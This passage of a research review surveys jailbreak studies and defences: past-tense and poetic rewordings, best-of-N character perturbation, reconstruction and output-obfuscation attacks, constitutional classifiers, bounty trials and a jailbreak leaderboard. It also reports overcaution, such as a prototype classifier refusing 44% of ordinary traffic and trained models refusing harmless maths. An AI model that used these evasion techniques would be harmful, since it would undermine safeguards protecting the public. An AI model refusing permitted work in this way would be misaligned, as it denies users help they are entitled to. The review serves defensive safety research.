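The study also includes a rare measurement of a separate classifier. OpenAI's o1 models came with input filters that blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the same rewording weakened both the filters and the models' own refusals.

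Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, past tense | Harmless borderline requests refused |
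|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests the model hadn't seen, but reducing the attack's success rate to zero made the model refuse about one in five of the harmless requests. Ordinary users would notice this less, since the researchers chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The researchers also think more data would improve the trade-off. But the test used the same tense and the same kind of rewriting as the training, so it shows only that developers can patch a rewording they already know about.

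### Requests in verse

A year later, rewriting requests as poetry worked on many newer models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard test set into verse, then sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The verse raised the average attack success rate from 8% to 43%. A smaller set of 20 handmade poems had a 62% success rate, though the results tables don't include a rate for prose versions of those poems.

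The averages hide large differences between companies:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for this weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 even gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. The differences between models suggest that a developer can do a lot to reduce the weakness. The results don't show how, because Bisconti and colleagues sent their requests through each company's standard interface, where they couldn't distinguish better refusal training from a hidden classifier.

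In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model was the hardest to attack and the largest was the easiest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to interpret metaphorical requests. That would fit the earlier result with encoded text, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 because it was less able to interpret the text.

The grading has some problems. Three AI models decided by majority vote whether an answer was unsafe, and all three were among the 25 models tested. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. The criteria counted any answer that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, even if it contained no useful instructions. The team checked the graders against human labels on 600 answers and reports strong agreement. The broad criteria can't easily explain the fivefold increase, since they applied to the prose requests too, but they could exaggerate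 it if models tend to answer poems with vague poetry.

Bisconti and colleagues don't know which feature of verse gets models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. It could be the metaphors, the rhythm, the unusual vocabulary or the story. Without knowing this, a developer can add poems to the training data but can't tell which other styles should also be added.

### Thousands of small variations

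An attacker who can easily try many random rewordings doesn't need a clever one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the characters of 159 harmful requests and sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 10,000 versions of each. They got harmful answers to 78% of the requests, compared with 0.6% when they sent each original once.

Success rose with the number of attempts, N, roughly according to a power law:

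−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant a sets the model's initial resistance, and b sets how quickly that resistance falls with more attempts.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. The predicted success rate is about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

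Success climbs ever more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

A power law lets a defender forecast the success rate of many attempts from a small test. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. However, their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

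One possible explanation, from Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), is that the power law isn't quite right. In Biroli's mathematical model, each request has its own difficulty, drawn from a bell curve, and the exponent b slowly grows as N increases. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then underestimate a persistent attacker, as some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did. Biroli fitted the model to results from 100 variations of each request and could predict the results of 10,000. The tests used five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the models' internal representation of the text, which a user of a hosted service can't do. The exact curve for a large hosted model is therefore still uncertain.

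With 500 attempts, changing the text gave 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of resending the same text, depending on the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N result is meaningful only if the attempts really differ. But a version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. The attacker's success is therefore mostly luck, and unlike someone with a universal jailbreak, they must search again for the next question.

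### What refusals respond to

Small changes in form can sometimes remove a refusal. Studying the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses a harmless request, could help show what the model is responding to.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces these false positives to harmless phrases in the training data. For example, a request for help faking a customer testimonial also mentions making a video, so a model that learns to refuse the whole request may come to associate refusal with making videos. Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

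To test this, the researchers removed the harmful intent from harmful training requests and kept everything else. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything refused 4% of these cleaned requests. After it was trained to refuse the harmful originals, it refused all of the cleaned ones. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training only lowered this to 71%. The model refused cleaned requests less often when they were less like the originals, with the rate falling to 45% for the least similar.

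This also suggested a repair, so the team replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 based on the triggers. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of ordinary chat requests from 57% to 21%. But the share of harmful requests the model answered on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%. A model that refuses nearly all school maths is an extreme case, and the team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these figures are better evidence about the mechanism than about commercial models.

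Jordan's study began with a sales technique called door-in-the-face, in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. On 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about institutions, the technique raised Claude Opus 5's compliance rate from 29% to 66% but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25% to 2%. It did not significantly raise any model's compliance on refused requests from public test sets.

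Jordan thought the difference was in what an answer would provide. Most of the refused requests from the test sets asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan took 265 such requests, which models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered only about 29 on all four.

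We shouldn't count those 263 answers as jailbreaks, because the rewording reduced what was requested. A model that explains how a fraud works but won't write the fraudulent email is arguably behaving as intended. None of the 265 came from the most harmful group of test requests.

Both papers give evidence that models do not simply refuse certain topics, but their results differ for requests that keep the subject and drop the harmful part. The models that Xue and colleagues trained still refused these requests, while Jordan's nearly always answered them.

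The most likely reason is the difference in training. Xue and colleagues used a narrow set of examples to teach small models to refuse, whereas Jordan tested commercial models whose developers have had years to reduce false positives, perhaps with harmless examples much like the 248. Jordan also picked requests to which the models already responded inconsistently, so a small change might have been enough. The rewriting changed both the wording and the thing requested, so some of the effect could come from losing trigger phrases. As Jordan acknowledges, the study still needs a control group of requests that ask for the same usable content in new words.

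Jordan's result also suggests another reason the past-tense attack may work. A question about how people once did something looks like a request for an explanation, which models tend to allow, but the answer can still contain usable instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw signs of this in o1's reasoning summaries, where the model noted that a request might be harmful but often treated it as history and answered it. In such cases, the model has judged the request by the kind of answer it seems to call for, then written a more detailed one.

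### Training on variants of a new jailbreak

Developers can't list every rewording in advance, but they may not need to if they can react quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that starts from a single successful jailbreak. A language model writes up to 1,000 variants, each using the same strategy for a different harmful request. The developer then trains a safeguard on the variants and on harmless requests.

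The team compared five safeguards against six families of attack, including encoded text, fictional framing and gradual escalation. Fine-tuning an input classifier worked best. After one example from each family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold for unseen altered versions. Lists of text patterns also worked well on the original types but much less well on the altered ones.

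The machine-written variants accounted for much of the improvement. Training on the single examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both types of test, while training on the full set of variants lowered it to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues report only a minimal increase in refusals of harmless requests, but this isn't comparable to the much larger increase from the past-tense repair, because the tests used different kinds of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while Peng and colleagues used ordinary chat messages from the same collection as their harmless training examples. Their test would miss most of the false positives that Xue and colleagues describe.

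Anthropic adopted the method for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes training classifiers on machine-written variants of new jailbreaks, with the aim of fixing each jailbreak within days to weeks. According to the companion *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting the classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, but attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need weeks or months of work. Clymer and colleagues were more optimistic and imagined daily updates.

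Whether a fix within days is fast enough depends on the harm. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so blocking a jailbreak after a week could still interrupt them, but it would not prevent a harm that needs only one answer. The provider also has to notice the jailbreak, and an attacker with a good one has a strong reason to keep it secret. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would detect harmful answers. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design jailbreaks to evade it.

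### What laboratory prompts and automatic graders leave out

Nearly all of these experiments use short requests from fixed lists, and most stop after one harmful answer to each request. Someone with a real project would ask follow-up questions, notice mistakes and need the later steps as much as the first. A success rate over 100 unrelated requests doesn't measure how often an attacker could get harmful answers to all ten requests in a connected series.

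The experiments also leave out many of the protections on a hosted model. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. They could also send 10,000 versions of a request without losing their account, which would not be possible with a provider that bans accounts. Bans matter less for requests that succeed after few attempts, and more than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100.

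Human checking fixes only some of the problems with automatic graders. Hughes and colleagues read every answer that their grader had flagged and removed the false alarms. But the search had sometimes already stopped at a false alarm, so the curves for some models level off too early, which makes those models look safer than they are.

The largest omission in these experiments is the quality of the answers. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the right topic as a success, without scoring its accuracy. Hughes and colleagues counted relevant information even when it was incomplete, reasoning that fragments can be useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the o1 models' answers to past-tense requests were often too general to help an attacker much, even though the success rate, as graded by GPT-4, was 78% for one model and 84% for the other.

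## Paid human trials of classifier-guarded models

Anthropic's trials of its constitutional classifiers are more demanding than most experiments on rewording. The company paid people to attack a complete system, and the top prizes required detailed answers to a whole list of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### From written rules to a working classifier

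Constitutional classifiers are safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
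2. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category and answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in several ways at once.
4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
5. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and fine-tunes language models on the whole collection.

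The third step addresses what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. A translated request keeps its original label, so the training data includes harmful requests in many of the forms that ordinary safety examples leave out. The harmless list keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry as harmful.

The input classifier scores the whole request before the model answers. It also learns to block requests that set up a private code for the answer, because the first-generation output classifier receives only the answer and couldn't interpret the code.

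The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. The user has already seen everything up to that point and will see nothing after it, so a single high score settles the matter. For most of its training the classifier therefore moves gradually towards using the highest score so far:

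p_t = max σ(z_i), taken over all tokens i up to t.

Here z_i is the raw score at token i, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, so the classifier begins with each token's own score.

An output classifier that stops an answer partway could still let harmful text through first. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of the attempts, the visible part was already harmful.

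### The first trial

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws, known as bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. They included academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers, and Anthropic told them how the system was built.

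The testers had two months to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. A grading model compared each answer with a rubric, a list of details that usually appear when an unguarded model answers the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's average answer. For most of the trial, testers could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

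None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had them for more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and no tester passed more than six across all their reports.

The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from server logs, calibrated against hours reported by 69 testers. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers may have overstated their hours, so the true figure could be lower.

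The result also depends on counting a jailbreak as universal only if it answered all ten questions. If a majority had been enough, the nine best reports would have counted. But many of the passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Testers often replaced dangerous terms with vaguer ones and got general technical information that happened to match the rubric, or they asked for very long answers, which earned points through their length.

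One report seemed to win, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count the report as a win because the classifier had worked. Excluding it was fair in a test of the classifier, but it would make no difference to an attacker which part of the system had failed.

The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impossible to sell. The trial showed that classifiers could resist these testers, but not that they could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

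Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Without safeguards, only about 16% of attacks succeeded, because testers had reworded many requests so heavily that even a fully cooperative model gave nothing harmful. Refusal training lowered the success rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

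To estimate what this means for a real weapons project, the team imagined a process with many steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the guarded model, they assumed that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail, with a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

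The difference compounds with each step. The safeguards make success about 8 times less likely for a ten-step process and about 36,000 times less likely for 50 steps, though in the paper's own simulation the 50-step figure is nearer 100,000. This helps show why incomplete answers matter, but the large numbers come from assuming that nobody can recover from a mistake. A real attacker could notice a failed step and ask again.

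### Fewer refusals, and a synthetic test

Anthropic then built a more practical version. It wrote a longer list of harmless topics, changed the blocking thresholds, and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers. This version covered only chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. They included attacks designed to get around classifiers, and the paper reports strong results on techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. But a test with machine-written prompts doesn't measure how well the classifiers work against a person who tries something else after being blocked.

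In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, and it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer.

These figures are for a different system from the one in the trial. When the team applied the improved method to the trial's broader set of rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. When the paper came out, the version with an acceptable refusal rate had been tested only against synthetic attacks, while the version that human testers had attacked refused far too much.

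### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, and to pass each one, participants had to get the model to answer a question about chemical weapons in enough detail. An automatic grader checked each answer and displayed the result. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

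The system withstood attacks for five days. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. By the end, 339 people had passed the first question, and four had passed all eight. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The most successful methods were familiar forms of rephrasing, such as encodings, role play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

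According to Anthropic's later safeguards report, each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. A strategy that worked on seven questions did not transfer directly to the eighth, which took at least three more hours. Across the eight questions, the passing answers earned about 70% as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answers. That may understate what the jailbreaks could do, because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

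The demonstration was easier than real misuse in two ways. Anthropic points out that a real attacker has no grader and might have to follow dangerous instructions to find out whether they are correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering blocks and retrain the classifiers against new attacks.

Still, the demonstration gave attackers a fairer chance than the first trial, where testers had only one retry and faced a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic. These differences may explain why the public found a universal jailbreak and the invited testers didn't.

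The system Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 used smaller classifiers with a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warned that it might be less robust than the demonstration suggested. Before the launch, Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty on an updated version, with rewards of up to $25,000. By then, bounties and other red teaming had turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which the company said it could fix.

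### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that beat the first-generation classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the user gets a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through innocent material and having the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the user gets a harmful answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it, for instance with metaphors or code words.

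These disguises can make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so 32% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

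The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless until we know the user has just defined the phrase as code for dangerous chemicals. The exchange classifier also helps against requests scattered in pieces, because the hidden question often appears in the answer when the model starts to reassemble it.

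In new paid trials, testers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got passing answers to more than five of them. As before, the pass mark was half the unguarded model's rubric score. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt first-generation system, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query was a little over 50% lower for the exchange classifier.

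These counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The count of attacks that worked on all eight questions also favours the exchange classifier, but it is even smaller. Four such attacks worked on the first-generation system, taking 27 hours each on average, and one worked on the exchange classifier, taking 100 hours. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old output classifier, and it cost 50% more to run than the first-generation system.

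### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

c1 + f × c2,

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of exchanges passed on. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the cost of running the expensive check on everything. The cheap check accounts for 77% of what remains, so any further saving had to come mainly from there.

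The first check, which uses little compute, can raise many false alarms because the more compute-intensive second classifier clears most of them before the user notices anything. But the first check must miss few attacks, because the cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. An attack can therefore succeed by getting past either stage, whereas it would have to get past both if each could block on its own. If the first check flags 99% of attacks and the second classifier blocks 95% of those, the cascade stops 94%, slightly fewer than the second classifier would stop if it saw everything. Anthropic therefore set the first check to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red teaming.

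The second generation replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b).

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only the final sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

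Each of the probe's training labels covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. A simple training method would teach the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. The team's method gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so training does little to raise the score of a harmless opening. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

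On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did better than the low-compute classifier and almost as well as the high-compute one, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the high-compute classifier worked best. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, much as Yang found when pairing an AI judge with a list of text patterns. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. The recorded attacks can't test this because none were written to evade the probe.

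In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the compute-heavy classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Since c1 is now close to zero, average compute is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade, which is the eightfold saving the team reports.

### The second generation's results

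Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top reward was now $35,000, with bonuses for especially detailed answers. Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones and their rubrics to practise on. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that got passing answers to all eight questions.

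Cunningham and colleagues also ran the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which means that it scored requests without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05%, or 500 requests per million. The paper compares four systems:

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Requests refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 730 |
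| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute uses the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, as its baseline. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering, which cut the exchange classifier's own compute to about a third. Anthropic puts the remaining compute at roughly 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

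On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system and measured it on real traffic, it refused 730 requests per million, compared with 500 for the new system. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, from 0.38% (3,800 per million) to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper, which counted extra refusals across whole conversations. Refusals are not necessarily all false positives, since some of the blocked requests may have been real attempts to get dangerous information.

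### Reading "no universal jailbreak found"

If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. On that assumption, 1,736 hours without a discovery is good evidence that people like these testers would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work, which is about a week for a team of 15 working full time.

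In 695,000 queries to the rebuilt first-generation system, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. They found none in 198,000 queries to the newest system. At the first generation's rate, we would expect about one in that many queries, with a 32% chance of none. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the newest system is harder to break completely than the first generation was.

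The cascade without a probe had a more convincing clean result. Bounty testers sent it 569,000 queries and found no complete jailbreaks, where the old rate would predict three. If the cascade were no better, the chance of finding none would be about 4%. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was evidence about bounty testers, but it didn't hold for more skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) that automated attacks can produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers, though developing the attack took months.

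A large total of hours can also come from many people who each spent little time. In the first trial, the 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, for a total of 4,720. Every winner of the public demonstration needed at least 33 hours. Some testers will have worked much longer than the average, but a hundred people who each give up after a day or two are not equivalent to one person who keeps going for months.

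Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who earned $26,000, the maximum reward at the time, for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. But most testers don't win the maximum. The first trial paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public demonstration paid about $15 per hour. These rates are enough to attract hobbyists and some professionals, but they may not attract the best people for long. The trials also provide little evidence about governments or criminal groups that can pay full-time specialists.

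Feedback, by contrast, made the trials easier than real attacks. Testers learned which answers passed, and in the demonstration they could check as often as they liked. One question took the successful participants at least 40 rounds of grading. A real attacker without scientific training would get no such feedback and might not notice a wrong answer. An expert could judge the answers without a grader but has less to gain from the model.

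The trials suggest that Anthropic's classifiers should stop many casual attackers, as long as nobody publishes a working jailbreak. Before Anthropic had these classifiers, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Finding one that worked against the guarded systems took skilled people tens of hours, usually with feedback that a real attacker would lack, and the answers often lost detail.

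Anthropic still runs a bounty for such jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions, and gives accepted testers free access to its latest guarded model. Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed, so outsiders depend on the company to learn how often testers succeed.

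The classifiers also have a narrow purpose. Anthropic says that the protections it activated in 2025 aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single, commonly available facts. They also don't address harms outside CBRN weapons, so a trial in which no one gets past them provides no evidence about whether the model can be misused for fraud, for example.

Other layers have to detect the misuse that classifiers let through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after answering. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, which is far too many to block but more tolerable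 when a flag only marks a conversation for possible review. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Even a perfect classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left these classifiers off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

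## Standard test batteries that compare developers

A test battery runs the same prepared attacks on every model, which lets researchers compare them. Anthropic's trials don't allow a comparison between Claude and its competitors, because no other company gave similar testers the same questions and rewards.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public leaderboard that ranks leading models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how the team built its attacks from 67 techniques. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. The techniques fall into four groups:

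- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document
- 21 augmentations, which support the request without containing it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer

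Each attack combines one core strategy with any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. Over 100 million combinations are possible, so the team took a sample. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. The attacks in both sets were spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies, which kept the red teamer from simply refining a favourite.

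The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical information that has few harmless uses.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). Anthropic's first trial required success on every question, but there were only ten. To save money, Timm's team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

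### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The table counts any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's met that standard. Both sets tended to succeed most often in the same places. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and susceptible model, so a random search already shows where a weak model is weakest. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that many of the most effective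 techniques weren't technical.

Some of the difference between models seems to come from filters. Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider blocked them before the model wrote anything. Anthropic blocked every request to Fable 5. Google blocked at least 97% of the biological requests to Gemini but very few of the others, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on Gemini. A model can also resist jailbreaks when the provider blocks few requests beforehand. OpenAI blocked at most a fifth of the chemical, nuclear and explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet no universal jailbreak was found for it in those domains.

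FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often a service refuses harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would tie for first place. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a battery of just over 1,000 expert-written attacks, pairs each attack with a harmless prompt on a corresponding subject and publishes a separate score for refusals of the harmless prompts. A similar score would make FAR.AI's results easier to interpret.

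The same two models came first and last on a different test battery. In August 2026 the security vendor F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 at the top of its leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

These rankings apply only to the versions tested. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in every other domain. Newer models can also be less resistant even when the company has done well before. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models, which reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust what the models refuse.

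### What the prices mean

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the team's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. The figure applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report requires a universal jailbreak to work in only one domain, and neither set of attacks produced a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

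An appendix to the technical report estimates the cost for an attacker who wants just one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × R.

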